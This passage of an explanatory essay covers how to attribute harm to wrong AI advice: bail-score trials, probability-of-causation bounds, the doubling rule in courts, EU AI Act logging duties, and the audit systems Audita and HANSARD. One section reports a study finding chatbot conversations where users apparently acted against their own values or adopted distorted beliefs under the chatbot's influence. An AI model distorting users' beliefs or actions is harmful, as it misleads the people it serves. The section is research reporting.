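| New violent crime | 5.2% | 6.3% |

Imai and colleagues conclude that the score had little overall effect on decisions or on what people did afterwards. But the trial was too small to rule out effects large enough to matter. For new crimes, the margin of error on the difference is about four percentage points either way. The score could have prevented about 45 of the 948 people whose judge saw it from committing a new crime, or led about 32 more of them to commit one.

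Imai and colleagues also estimate that the judge's decision could affect whether someone appeared in court for only 13% of people. Another 67% would have appeared whatever the judge decided, and 20% would have missed a court date even with high bail. This estimate assumes that stricter bail never makes anyone more likely to miss court, and that the data included everything that influenced both the judge and the outcome. Imai and colleagues doubt the second assumption, because lawyers sometimes told the judge about a person's job or family, but their results changed little when they allowed for some missing information.

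### Judge, score or both

The score can change a judge's decisions even when its average effect is near zero. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed a slightly updated version of the Dane County data and found that the judge agreed with the recommendation 5.6 percentage points more often after seeing it. The counts in an earlier version of the paper (2024) show changes in both directions. When the tool recommended cash bail, the judge imposed it in 43% of cases without seeing the recommendation and 52% after seeing it. When the tool recommended a signature bond, the judge imposed cash bail in 15% of cases without seeing the recommendation and 11% after seeing it. These changes roughly cancelled out in the total.

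Ben-Michael and colleagues wanted to know whether the score made the judge's decisions more accurate. They count a decision as wrong if the judge releases somebody who then offends, or requires cash bail from somebody who wouldn't have offended if released. Nobody can observe the second kind of error, because it depends on what a person who received cash bail would have done with a signature bond. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

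Randomisation makes it possible to measure the change in these invisible errors without being able to count them. The reasoning goes like this:

1. Chance decided which cases came with a score, so both groups should contain the same share of "safe" people, meaning those who wouldn't offend if released.
2. We can see how many safe people the judge released in each group, because they went home and didn't offend.
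3. If the judge released more safe people after seeing the score, cash bail must have fallen on fewer safe people by the same amount.

In the 2020 data, 52.4% of people were released and then committed no new crime when the judge decided without the score, compared with 53.1% when the judge had it. The share of people who received unnecessary cash bail must therefore have been 0.7 percentage points lower with the score, apart from chance differences between the groups. An auditor could use the same argument for patients who stay in hospital unnecessarily.

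Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement in the judge's accuracy. They also compared the judge with a policy of always following the score. The trial included no cases decided by the score alone, so they could only put upper and lower limits on the difference. Those limits still showed that following the score would have imposed unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge did. Replacing the judge with a large language model also gave worse results.

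The Utah trial was much larger, with 9,855 first-arrest cases, and the score clearly changed decisions. Judges released 18.3% of people without bail when they didn't see the score and 23.6% when they did. The published percentages imply rearrest rates of about 16.3% without the score and 17.1% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Advice can thus change many decisions while having little effect on the harms that the trial measures. These figures don't count the harm to people who stay in jail because they can't pay unnecessary bail.

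Both trials compare having the score with not having it, so neither isolates the effect of wrong scores. A hospital could isolate that effect by copying one feature of the Dane County trial, where staff calculated the score even when the judge wouldn't see it. If the hospital ran the triage tool on every patient but hid the label from clinicians for half of them, it could later identify the mislabelled patients in both halves. With 1,000 mislabelled patients in each half, 260 would come to harm where clinicians saw the label and 180 where they didn't. The comparison would give the 80 harms directly, and it would still be fair if the tool erred mostly on unusual patients.

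However, being in a trial may change how people behave. A judge who sees the score in half of all cases may learn its patterns and apply them to the other half, which makes the two groups look more alike than they should. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the Dane County data to simulate how such reactions can bias the measured effect of a tool. Randomising by clinician or ward would reduce this problem, but the trial would then need more patients, because patients with the same clinician tend to have similar results.

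### When the supplier updates the model

A relative risk can go out of date when the tool changes. Suppose the triage tool's supplier halves its error rate, so that it mislabels 500 patients instead of 1,000. An auditor who still uses the old relative risk of 1.86 will expect 60 extra harms. But clinicians may trust the better tool more. If they now send home 50% of the patients it wrongly labels "low risk", 30% of all the mislabelled patients come to harm, and there are 80 extra harms. That is fewer than the original 120, but each error now causes more harm on average, and the attributable fraction among the exposed has risen from 46% to 53%.

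Hospitals can't run a new trial for every update. Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness*, propose running the new model on the old trial's cases to see where its predictions differ, and then calculating limits on how people would have fared with it. Their method makes four main assumptions:

- A correct prediction never leads to a worse outcome than a wrong one would have for the same person.
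- People trust a more accurate model more, so its correct predictions help at least as much as those of a less accurate model, and its wrong ones do at least as much damage.
- One "neutral" prediction, such as raising no alert, leaves people to act as they would without any model. The method works without this assumption, but the limits may be wider.
- The outcome has a known minimum and maximum.

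Suppose the old tool mislabelled a patient and the new one labels him correctly. The first assumption implies that the new tool would have done at least as well for patients like him as the old one did. The second assumption implies the same if both tools give him the same correct label and the new one is more accurate. Where the trial offers no useful comparison, the method uses the worst and best possible outcomes. Averaging over all patients gives a lower and an upper limit.

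The first assumption may not hold. A clinician who distrusts the tool might do the opposite of what it recommends, so that correct advice causes harm. Zhang and colleagues provide tests that can catch such failures. For example, if a trial included two models, an auditor can look at patients for whom only one model was right. If those patients did better on average with the model that was wrong, the assumption is false. Passing the test doesn't prove the assumption, since it can fail for some patients even when the average looks right.

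Zhang and colleagues tested their method on people's details and risk scores from the Dane County trial. They simulated the judges and outcomes so that they knew the right answer, and scored outcomes from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

| New model | Older data | Limits | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same scores, many more alerts | Trial of a cautious model | 0.43 to 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Retrained model | Trial of a cautious model | 0.62 to 0.74 | 0.73 |
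| Cautious alerts | No trial, records from before the tool | 0.62 to 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Many more alerts | No trial, records from before the tool | 0.35 to 0.80 | 0.70 |

The limits always contained the true value and were narrower than those of an earlier method, but even the closest pair was 12 percentage points apart. The fictitious tool lowers the risk of harm by only 2.8 points, from 18% to 15.2%. A hospital could use the method to rule out a disastrous update, but probably not to tell whether a new version had made patients slightly safer or slightly less safe.

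It also requires knowing the correct answer for everyone in the trial. That is feasible when doctors eventually confirm the diagnosis, but harder with a chatbot, where several replies may be acceptable. An auditor also can't replay an old conversation with a new chatbot, because the user's second message would have depended on the new chatbot's first reply.

Applying a relative risk from one population to another causes similar trouble. *Attributing the burden of cancer at work* cites an example by Greenland that combined Swedish and American data. The attributable fraction was 25% when he divided people into exposed and unexposed, but 15% when he used three levels of exposure. "Wrong advice" is as crude a category as "exposed", because it covers both a dose that is slightly too high and one that is ten times too high. One chatbot's errors may include more tenfold overdoses than another's.

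### When everybody uses the tool

Once every hospital has the tool, there are no hospitals without it to use as a comparison group. An auditor can still compare cases where the advice was correct with cases where it was wrong, but needs another source for the "no tool" baseline.

Records from before the tool arrived are the obvious comparison, and Zhang and colleagues treat them as a trial with only a control group. But other things also change over time. If a better drug arrived in the same year as the tool, the drug's benefits will be attributed to the tool. A gradual introduction helps, because hospitals that adopt the tool later show what would have happened over the same months without it. Ben-Michael and colleagues report that researchers have used both staggered introductions and cut-off scores to study algorithms in the courts. If the triage tool labels patients "low risk" when they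 score below 50, those who score 49 and 51 are nearly identical but get different labels. Comparing them shows how the label affects borderline patients, but not how it affects the obvious cases.

An outage also briefly shows how the hospital works without its tool, but this may not be the right baseline, because clinicians who have relied on the tool for five years may be out of practice. If they send home 25% of patients during an outage, but would have sent home 20% had the hospital never bought the tool, the comparison makes the tool look better than it is.

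Air pollution researchers have long lacked an unexposed group to study, because everyone breathes the air, so they compare days and places with more or less pollution. Faustini and Davoli report that a rise of 10 micrograms per cubic metre in daily PM10 (airborne particles up to 10 micrometres across) is associated with 0.44% more deaths within two days. An auditor could similarly compare months or hospitals in which a tool was wrong more or less often, if patients and staffing were similar.

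Faustini and Davoli also note that even a weak effect is an important public health problem when many people are exposed. If everyone receives the advice, p is 1, and Levin's formula reduces to (RR − 1)/RR. With a relative risk of 1.01, about one harm in a hundred is attributable to the advice, or nearly 10,000 in a million. Yet a trial the size of Dane County's would have almost no chance of detecting an effect that small.

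## How probable is it that the advice caused one particular harm?

Of the 1,000 patients whom the triage tool wrongly labels "low risk", 260 come to harm, which is 120 more than would with correct labels. Given those rates, the probability that the label caused the harm to one of those 260 patients is at least 46% (120 divided by 260), and could be anything up to 100%. An auditor who opens one of the 260 files and puts the probability at exactly 46% would be treating the group's attributable fraction as one person's probability. *Relation of probability of causation to relative risk and doubling dose* (Greenland, 1999) describes this as one of the most common errors that experts make when they advise courts, and adds that it has entered precedents and legislation.

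### Why even a perfect trial gives only a range

The probability of causation, or PC, is the probability that a person who received the wrong output and came to harm would have escaped the harm under the baseline. Let Y₁ be what happens to a patient with the wrong label and Y₀ what happens to the same patient with the correct one. Then:

PC = P(Y₀ = 0 | X = 1, Y₁ = 1)

Judea Pearl calls this the probability of necessity. It is the chance that the harm passes the but-for test.

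Suppose the hospital could assign wrong and correct labels at random to as many patients as it liked, and found that exactly 26% came to harm with the wrong label and 14% with the correct one. Of every 1,000 patients, 260 would come to harm if they all had the wrong label, and 140 if they all had the correct one. Each patient gets only one label, so the trial can't establish how many would come to harm whichever label they got.

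- If all 140 are among the 260, the label caused the other 120 harms, and PC is 120/260, or 46%.
- If none of the 140 are among the 260, every one of the 260 would have escaped with a correct label, and PC is 100%. The wrong label must then have protected 140 other patients.

With R₁ for the risk after wrong advice and R₀ for the risk under the baseline, the general bounds are:

1 − 1/RR ≤ PC ≤ (1 − R₀)/R₁

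We replace a lower bound below 0 with 0 and an upper bound above 1 with 1. The upper bound falls below 1 only when the two risks add up to more than 100%, because then some people would be harmed with or without the advice. In the hospital, the upper bound is 0.86/0.26, or about 3.3, so the trial only narrows the probability to between 0.46 and 1.

Even this range holds only if the patient resembles the people in the trial and nothing that affected his prospects also made the tool more likely to mislabel him. *A review of causal inference in forensic medicine* (Meilia, Freeman and Zeegers, 2020) describes a disagreement among experts about whether to report a range at all. Some argue that a probability already expresses uncertainty, so putting bounds on it only adds more. But the range expresses a separate uncertainty about what the probability is. In the hospital case, the trial can't show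 where the probability lies between 46% and 100%. An expert who testifies to "70%" has chosen that figure on other grounds, and a court should know that.

*Epidemiological evidence in law* (Broadbent, 2015) gives another reason to treat 1 − 1/RR as a lower bound. Smoking may have caused a man's lung cancer even if his genes would have given him the disease anyway. The but-for test misses such cases of preemption, so the PC defined above excludes them. An auditor who uses the NESS test should therefore expect the true figure to be higher still.

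### The doubling rule in court

When the relative risk is above 2, the lower bound is above 50%, which meets the usual standard of proof in a civil case. Some American courts have turned this into a rule. *Cook v. United States* (1982) concerned people who developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, after a swine flu vaccination. A federal court in California held that if vaccination more than doubled the risk, there was "a greater than 50% chance" that a given case was attributable to it. The ruling is listed in Tortini's *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks*, on a lawyer's blog. According to the same list, an appeal court rejected a similar "doubling dose" analysis in 1999, in the litigation over the Three Mile Island nuclear accident.

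The rule is sound in one direction. In an example from *Bounding the Probability of Causation in Mediation Analysis* (Dawid, Murtas and Musio, 2018), 30% of people who take a drug die, compared with 12% of those who don't. The relative risk is 2.5, so the probability that the drug killed a particular user who died is at least 60%. Broadbent makes the same point against South Korea's Supreme Court. If smokers are 20 times as likely to get a disease, the probability that smoking caused it is at least 95% for a typical smoker who has it. The court had reasoned that group data can't prove the cause of one smoker's cancer while other causes remain possible, which would be right if the law required certainty.

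The rule can't be reversed, because a relative risk below 2 means only that the *lower bound* on the probability is below 50%. In 1994, the first edition of a reference manual for American federal judges linked the relative risk to the 50% standard. Tortini reports that defence lawyers quickly embraced this as a requirement that claimants show a relative risk above 2. The triage tool's relative risk is 1.86, so its supplier might say that the label probably didn't cause the patient's harm. That doesn't follow, because the probability could be anywhere from 0.46 to 1. It would follow if we also knew that wrong labels never protect anybody, and if the auditor knew nothing else about the case.

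Compensation schemes can make the same mistake. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Probability of causation for occupational cancer after exposure to ionizing radiation*, trace the use of probability of causation (PC) for radiation-related cancer to American estimates of 1985, and report that Korea has calculated it for compensation cases since 2005. *The work-relatedness at a case of acute lymphoblastic leukemia*, a report on a radiation oncologist with the disease, counts radiation as a cause if PC is above 50%. Its formula divides the excess relative risk (RR − 1) by one plus that excess. This is the attributable fraction, so a worker who scores 40% may still have a disease that radiation probably caused.

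The American manual later warned that the doubling rule can also fail when an exposure only makes a disease occur earlier. Tortini's *ALI Reporters Are Snookered by Racette Fallacy* (2015) replies that epidemiologists can calculate relative risks for specific periods after exposure. This helps, but Morfeld's example of the twins showed that methods that account for timing can still give too low a figure.

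### Using the clinician's decision

The auditor usually knows something that the relative risk leaves out, namely whether the clinician sent the patient home. In the paper that introduced Ann and her medicine, Dawid and colleagues work out how much such a mediator helps. They prove a product rule. If the auditor observes each step in a chain, the probability that the first event caused the last is the product of the probabilities for the steps:

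PC = PC(label caused decision) × PC(decision caused harm)

The reasoning is that a different label could have changed the outcome only by changing the decision, and only if that change mattered to the patient. Multiplying the two probabilities requires three assumptions:

- The label affects the patient only through the decision.
- Nothing unrecorded influences both which label the tool displays and how the clinician decides.
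- Nothing unrecorded influences both how the clinician decides and how the patient fares.

Suppose the clinician sent the patient home. Clinicians send home 40% of patients after a wrong label and 10% after a correct one, so the probability that the label caused the decision is at least 30/40, or 0.75. Going home raises the risk of harm from 10% to 50%, so the probability that the decision caused the harm is at least 40/50, or 0.80. Multiplying these gives a lower bound of 0.60 on the probability that the label caused the harm. The upper bound on each of the two probabilities multiplied is 1.

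Now suppose she kept him in hospital and he came to harm there. The label could have caused this harm only if a correct label would have made her send him home. If the labels were correct, she and her colleagues would send home 100 of every 1,000 patients. At most, all 100 are among the 600 who stay after a wrong label, so the first probability lies between 0 and 100/600, or 0.17. The second lies between 0 and 1, because it's possible that every patient who came to harm in hospital would have been safe at home. Their product therefore lies between 0 and 0.17.

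If the auditor can't find out what the clinician decided, they can combine these two results. Of the 260 harmed patients, 200 went home, and the label caused between 120 and 200 of those harms. The other 60 stayed in hospital, and the label caused at most 10 of their harms. In total, the label caused between 120 and 210 of the 260 harms, so the probability that it caused any particular one is between 0.46 and 0.81.

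| What the auditor knows about decisions | Bounds on PC | PC with monotonicity |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.46 to 1 | 0.46 |
| The general rates, but not this decision | 0.46 to 0.81 | 0.46 |
| The clinician sent this patient home | 0.60 to 1 | 0.60 |
| The clinician kept this patient in hospital | 0 to 0.17 | 0 |

The last column assumes that a wrong label never makes a clinician keep a patient she would otherwise have sent home, and that going home never protects anyone. Either assumption alone makes PC exactly 0 for the patient who stayed in hospital.

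So a tool with a relative risk of 1.86, which fails the doubling rule, probably caused the harm to each patient who went home. But this result depends on the baseline. If we compare the wrong label with no tool, the first factor falls from 0.75 to 0.50 and the lower bound from 0.60 to 0.40, so the patient could no longer prove his case with these figures alone.

A 50% threshold also attributes too few or too many harms to the label over many files. Assuming monotonicity, the label caused 120 of the 260 harms. An auditor who doesn't look at the decisions would give each harm a probability of 0.46 and attribute none of them to the label. An auditor who looks at the decisions would attribute all 200 of the harms at home to it.

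### Why the decision can clear the label but seldom convict it

Political scientists who reconstruct single events call these two kinds of evidence "smoking guns" and "hoop tests". Finding a smoking gun would give great confidence in a claim. A claim must pass a hoop test to survive, but passing proves little. Dawid and colleagues show that mediators can supply hoop tests but not, in general, smoking guns. Finding that the patient stayed in hospital nearly rules out the label as a cause, while finding that he went home raises the lower bound only from 0.46 to 0.60.

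Observing more steps in the chain would not raise the lower bound much. Ann's is 0.50 when we know only that she took the medicine and is well. It would rise only to 0.58 if researchers observed an endless series of identical intermediate steps, each supporting causation, and to 0.67 with the most favourable chain of any kind. For the triage tool, the most favourable chain would bring the lower bound to 0.86, because a patient who went through every step from label to harm could still be one of the 14% who would have come to harm with a correct label.

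Checking some links in the causal chain also tells the auditor more than checking others. Dawid and colleagues imagine 121 dominoes in a row, where each one's fall makes the next almost certain to fall. Somebody knocked over the first, and the last has fallen. The probability that the first brought down the last is at least 0.461. Learning that the second domino fell raises this lower bound only to 0.463, because we already expected it to have fallen. Learning that the middle one fell raises it to 0.501. Similarly, a log entry confirming that the label appeared on the screen adds very little if the screen hardly ever fails. Evidence that the clinician changed her plan adds more, because she might easily have kept it.

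### What narrows the range further

**Covariates**, facts settled before the advice, are often more useful than mediators. Suppose half the hospital's clinicians send home 70% of patients after a wrong label and 10% after a correct one, while the other half ignore the tool and always send home 10%. The overall rates are still 40% and 10%. If the patient's clinician belongs to the first half, the first factor rises to 60/70 and the lower bound to 0.69. If the clinician belongs to the second half, the lower bound is 0, and under monotonicity PC is also 0.

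A provisional decision that the clinician recorded before seeing the label would be even better evidence. If she entered "keep in hospital", only the label changed her mind, and a correct label would not have done so, then the first factor is 1. PC is then at least 0.80, and the remaining uncertainty is whether keeping the patient in hospital would have prevented the harm.

A covariate can help even when nobody recorded it for the person concerned. Dawid, Murtas and Musio return to the example in which 30% of people who take a drug die, and 12% would have died without it. Suppose half the population has some trait. Among them, 60% die with the drug and nobody dies without it. Among the rest, nobody dies with the drug and 24% die without it. A user who died must have had the trait, so she would have survived without the drug. PC is therefore 1, although no one tested her for the trait. An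 unrecorded covariate can raise the lower bound on PC only if the exposure protects one of the groups.

**Monotonicity** reduces the range to a single value, but no trial can confirm it, because it concerns both of a patient's possible outcomes and a trial can observe only one. It may not hold here, since a wrong label can make a clinician suspicious and a hospital stay can itself cause harm. If 50 patients in every 1,000 stay in hospital only because the label made the clinician suspicious, the label must have changed the decision for 350 of the 400 who went home, not 300. The first factor then rises to 0.875 and the lower bound to 0.70, so evidence that the label protects some patients strengthens the case of a patient who was harmed after going home.

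**Ordinary records** can be combined with a trial. Jin Tian and Judea Pearl showed in 2000 how to do this when the people exposed in real life differ from those who weren't. Their lower bound is:

PC ≥ (harms in practice − harms if everyone had the baseline) / harms among the exposed

All three quantities are shares of the same population. Dawid, Murtas and Musio apply this to the drug. In everyday life, half the population takes it, and 18% of the users and 24% of the non-users die. The non-users' deaths amount to 12% of the whole population. The trial established that 12% of the population would die if nobody took the drug, so the non-users account for all of those deaths, and every user who died would have lived without it. The lower and upper bounds on the probability that the drug caused a user's death are therefore both 1, even though the lower death rate among users makes the drug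 look protective.

The same method can lower the figure. In the earlier case where the mislabelled patients are sicker than the rest, the wrong labels add only 60 harms. In practice, 1,520 of the 10,000 patients come to harm, whereas 1,460 would come to harm in a trial where a specialist corrects every label before the clinician sees it. The lower bound is then 60/260, or 0.23, instead of 0.46.

An auditor may have one dataset on clinicians' experience and another on patients' ages, with no records that contain both. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (Xie and Li, 2026) treats this as an optimisation problem, in which a computer searches the possible distributions of people's unseen responses for the smallest and largest PC consistent with all the data. The method allows outputs with more than two values, which suits a chatbot whose replies aren't simply right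 or wrong, and it also accepts mediators. *General Probabilities of Causation with Causal Knowledge* (2026) also uses mediators, to derive upper bounds on generalised versions of PC.

### When the advice bypasses the decision

The product rule can underestimate the probability that the label caused the harm if the advice also affects the patient by a route other than the human's decision. Suppose the ward nurses also see "low risk" and check those patients less often, so that 15% of patients who stay in hospital come to harm after a wrong label, compared with 10% after a correct one. For a harmed patient who would have stayed with either label, the probability that the wrong label caused the harm is at least (15 − 10)/15, or one in three, but the product rule with monotonicity gives 0.

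If the label affects harm only through the decision and nothing confounds the steps, then patients with the same decision should have the same rate of harm whatever their label. Rates of 15% with one label and 10% with the other would show that at least one of these assumptions is false, but equal rates would not prove that they are all true.

*New bounds for the Probability of Causation in Mediation Analysis* (Murtas, Dawid and Musio, 2016) extends the bounds to chains with such a second route, for cases where the auditor knows the general rates but not the individual decision. The lower bound remains 1 − 1/RR, but taking account of the mediator can raise or lower the upper bound. In one example the range narrows from 0.65–1 to 0.65–0.81, and in another it widens from 0.59–0.88 to 0.59–0.95. Since both calculations are valid, the paper recommends using the smaller upper bound.

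*Mediated probabilities of causation* (2024) separates harm caused through the mediator from harm caused directly. It shows that, even with the second route, the probability of harm through the mediator can't exceed the probability that the exposure caused the mediator. For the patient who stayed in hospital, the probability that the label harmed him *through the clinician's decision* is therefore at most 0.17, whatever the nurses did.

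### When hard cases mislead the clinician and also go badly

Confounding between the decision and the outcome is probably the more common problem. When symptoms are confusing, clinicians may rely more on the label, and the same patients may respond poorly to treatment. Suppose, as before, that 300 of the 400 patients who went home after a wrong label would have stayed in hospital if the label had been correct, but that these 300 include most of the patients with confusing symptoms. Of the 300, 180 come to harm at home, and 90 of those would have come to harm in hospital too. Only 20 of the other 100 patients come to harm.

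The mislabelled patients' files still show harm to 50% of those who went home and 10% of those who stayed. An auditor who multiplies 0.75 by 0.80 will still report 0.60. But the label caused only 90 of the 200 harms at home, so the correct figure is 0.45, which is below the 50% threshold rather than above it.

A trial with randomly assigned labels would avoid the error, because the auditor could count the excess harm instead of multiplying. Out of 1,000 patients, 260 come to harm with wrong labels and 170 would with correct ones, an excess of 90. If the label acts only through the decision and never makes a clinician keep a patient, all 90 must be among the 200 harmed at home. The probability that the wrong label caused a harm picked at random from those 200 is therefore at least 90/200, or 0.45, whatever else influenced both the clinician's decision and the outcome. In the original example,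 the same calculation gives 120/200, or 0.60.

### If chance affects the decision

All these calculations assume that a patient's two possible outcomes are fixed in advance, even if nobody knows them. But a clinician facing a borderline patient might have decided either way on the same evidence. That variation could be truly random, or it could come from causes we haven't measured. Höfler thought the distinction makes little practical difference in complex systems, but *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Watson and Beckers, 2026) shows that it sometimes matters for PC.

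In their models, chance can remain after we fix every cause. If we imagine a different label, we in effect draw the clinician's decision again, using the new label's probabilities. If the label and the decision stay the same, so does what followed from them.

Watson and Beckers prove that models with and without chance allow exactly the same combinations of outcomes, so without further assumptions the range is still 0.46 to 1. At the other extreme, suppose that only the label and pure chance affect the decision, and only the decision and pure chance affect the outcome. With a correct label, the clinician would then have had a 90% chance of keeping the patient, and a patient kept in hospital would have had a 90% chance of escaping harm. For a patient who went home, PC is exactly 0.81. But it is hard to believe that nothing else affects either step.

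The main change is to monotonicity, which is very demanding in its usual form if chance is real. It requires that, for every kind of patient and clinician, either a wrong label makes a discharge certain or a correct one makes it impossible. Watson and Beckers propose a weaker condition, stochastic monotonicity, under which a wrong label never makes a discharge less likely. This seems much easier to defend, but it gives a range for PC instead of a single value. If we apply their formula to both steps in the hospital, PC is between 0.60 and 0.93 for a patient who went home, and between 0 and 0.12 for one who stayed. If the decision is unknown, PC is between 0.46 and 0.74.

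The label only ever encourages discharge, so the 0.12 probability that it harmed a patient by keeping him in hospital comes from chance. The clinician happened to keep him, and if she had decided again with a correct label, she might have happened to send him home, where he might have been fine. Watson and Beckers acknowledge that their models count such accidents, and an auditor could reasonably decline to call them harm caused by the label.

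Other assumptions make sense only if chance is real. One is that no hidden circumstance ever makes a result certain. In a test on census-type data about education and income, this assumption cut the width of the range for PC from 0.344 to 0.069. But the analyst has to specify how far from certain every result remains, and the test used the true value, which the experimenters knew because they had built the model. A wrong guess can produce a narrow range that excludes the right answer.

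The lower bounds don't depend on whether chance is real, under ordinary monotonicity, the weaker kind or neither. So a patient who went home and has to show only that the label more probably than not caused his harm doesn't need to settle whether the clinician's decision was partly random. He needs good estimates of the four rates behind the 0.60, and records that support the assumptions for multiplying them.

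## What must be recorded for a case to be judged afterwards?

The probability that the wrong label caused a patient's harm is at least 0.60 if the clinician sent him home and at most 0.17 if she kept him in hospital. The supplier's log may not include her decision, because its software records what the tool displayed but not what happened next.

To judge a single case, an auditor needs at least six facts:

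| Record | Question it helps to answer | Does a chat log contain it? |
|---|---|---|
| The exact output and model version | Was the advice wrong, and what else might the system have said? | The output, yes; the version, sometimes |
| Whether and when the person saw it | Could it have influenced the decision? | Partly, from the person's replies |
| The person's judgement beforehand | What would they have done without it? | Only if they mentioned it |
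| Other advice they received | Was something else enough to produce the same decision? | Only if they mentioned it |
| The action they took | Did they follow the advice? | Rarely |
| The outcome | Was anyone harmed, and how? | Rarely |

The model version and the times of events are harder to record than they look. A product's name doesn't identify the model version, since suppliers often update a model without renaming it. Times are useful only if the clocks agree. If the supplier's server runs two minutes ahead of the hospital's system, a label that appeared just before the discharge can be recorded as coming after it.

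The hospital should also save a copy of the patient's file as it stood when the clinician decided. Staff keep adding results afterwards, and a reader who sees a blood test result that arrived the next morning will overestimate how obvious the danger was.

### Why chat logs end too early

A chatbot company stores the conversation because its servers produced half of it. But if a user asks about taking some tablets, the company doesn't learn whether they took them, or what happened afterwards, unless they come back and report it. The worst outcomes are among the least likely to appear in the log, because a user who dies can't report back.

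*Who's in Charge?* (2026), an analysis of conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, indicates how seldom logs contain such evidence. It found signs of "actualized action distortion", where a user seems to have acted against their own values under the chatbot's influence, in 0.018% of conversations, and signs that a user had adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048%. At a hundred million conversations a day, the volume the paper assumes for another estimate, those rates would mean about 18,000 and 48,000 conversations daily. But the counts can include only people whose later messages contained some trace of what happened, so they are better read as minimums than as estimates of how often people act on bad advice.

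The company could ask users a week later what they did, but the users who reply may not be representative. Linking conversations to medical records would be more reliable but much more intrusive.

### What European law requires companies to keep

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and must support monitoring once the system is in use. This requirement has been postponed to 2027 or 2028, depending on the type of system, according to *Article 12*, the Future of Life Institute's annotated copy of the rule. An ordinary chatbot usually isn't a high-risk system, so the rule doesn't cover it.

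Article 12 of the EU AI Act sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that recognise faces in a crowd. Their logs must include when each use started and ended, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result. Only the last item concerns a human decision, and it identifies the person without recording what they thought before they saw the match.

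The rule reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months may be enough when the harm appears quickly, as when a patient deteriorates overnight. But if a tool misses a slow-growing tumour, the provider could delete the log long before anyone discovers the error, unless "appropriate" requires a longer period. I think it should in such cases, but the article doesn't specify this.

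Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires a provider to investigate a serious incident after reporting it. During the investigation, the provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect later evaluation of the causes without first informing the authorities. The European Commission's draft guidance lists changes to consider, including software updates, new configurations, overwritten training data, disabled monitoring tools and modified log files.

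This creates a difficulty for a supplier that discovers a dangerous bug, because updating the tool protects future patients but may destroy evidence of what happened in an earlier case. The sensible course is to save a working copy of the old version, tell the authorities and then install the update. The article requires the supplier to notify the authorities but doesn't expressly require it to save a copy.

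The supplier also depends on the hospital for records of the decision and the outcome. Under the Commission's draft, an organisation that identifies a serious incident should tell the supplier within 24 hours. That would help to combine the hospital's records with the supplier's, provided somebody at the hospital has noticed that the tool might be involved.

### Audita

Two papers from August 2026 describe systems designed to compute causal verdicts from better records. Audita, by Du and Chen, works in four steps:

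1. **Recording.** Every message carries its author's digital signature, a list of the earlier messages it acts on, and the effect it is meant to have. The system stores messages in a record that nobody can alter without detection.
2. **Checking the effect.** Audita checks whether the intended effect of each message occurred and contributed to the harm. It discards messages whose effects never arrived, such as an order to a robot that someone had already locked.
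3. **Grading.** It applies the 2015, or modified, version of the Halpern-Pearl definition to the remaining messages and gives each participant a degree of responsibility.
4. **Re-running.** It removes the suspected cause, holds the relevant facts fixed and runs the events again. It reports the cause only if the risk of harm falls by a margin set in advance.

The second step deals with preemption before any counterfactual reasoning. Audita would drop a label that appeared after the clinician had signed the discharge.

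In the main test, copies of a language model solved school mathematics problems together. One planned, three worked on the problem, one combined their answers and one checked the result. Du and Chen measured error as the total difference between the reported degrees of responsibility and the correct ones. The usual method, in which a language model reads the log and names a culprit, had an error of 0.589. Audita's error was 0.170 with access to the correct answers and 0.159 without it. Among the alternatives, Shapley values had the lowest error, at 0.223.

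In 138 of the 145 failures analysed, both the solver that made the mistake and the agent that combined the answers were causes, because the second agent was supposed to combine them in a way that would have prevented the failure. A method that identifies only one cause misses the other. A clinician who has to check a label before acting on it is in much the same position as the second agent.

Audita did even better on simulated robot accidents, where it made no errors. When an accident had no culprit, the language-model judges always named one, although the instructions let them answer "NONE". Audita did not name a culprit in any of 300 such cases.

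The "correct" degrees come from the same theory of responsibility that Audita applies, so these results show that Audita computes the theory well, but not that the theory is right. The main test also used a 2024 model, Qwen2.5-72B, both as the judge and in the team it judged, and a current model might be a better judge.

Audita's weakest result came from the test most relevant to most auditors. Du and Chen tried a reduced version of it on 184 existing logs that nobody could re-run. It identified the agent at fault in 40.8% of them, compared with 41% to 51% for the language-model judges. Its advantage over the judges thus disappears when an auditor has only an ordinary log to read.

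### HANSARD

*HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design that nobody has yet built in full. It would record AI agents from outside whenever they call a model, use a tool, send a message, write to memory or delegate a task. For each run it would also store a "determinism capsule" containing the random seed, the sampling settings, the model version and every response from an outside tool. An investigator could then repeat the run with the same tool responses and without real side effects, such as a second payment or drug order.

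To test an agent's contribution, the investigator removes it, lets the others react, and repeats the run many times to see how often the harm still occurs. With redundant agents, this but-for test may find that nobody made a difference. HANSARD has two responses:

- If a backup agent would have stepped in, the investigator holds fixed that it did nothing and removes the first agent again. The design reports how many agents had to be held fixed in this way.
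- If two agents both acted and either was enough, holding one at its actual behaviour doesn't help. The investigator then compares removing all the agents together with removing each one alone.

The second comparison produces a number called the synergy residual:

residual = (effect of removing all − sum of the effects of removing each) / effect of removing all

Suppose two AI agents each rate a patient "low risk", and simple software discharges him if either does. Removing both agents prevents the harm but removing only one does not, so the harm came from the combination and the residual is (1 − 0)/1 = 1. If the software requires both ratings, removing either agent prevents the harm and the residual is (1 − 2)/1 = −1.

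The number can change, though, if a third agent replaces the simple software and makes the discharge decision. Removing that agent alone prevents the harm, so when either rating is enough, the residual falls from 1 to 0, although the two raters are as redundant as before. Advice to a person always has this structure, because somebody decides after the advisers have spoken. Sardianos and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't studied cases that combine redundant agents with agents acting in sequence.

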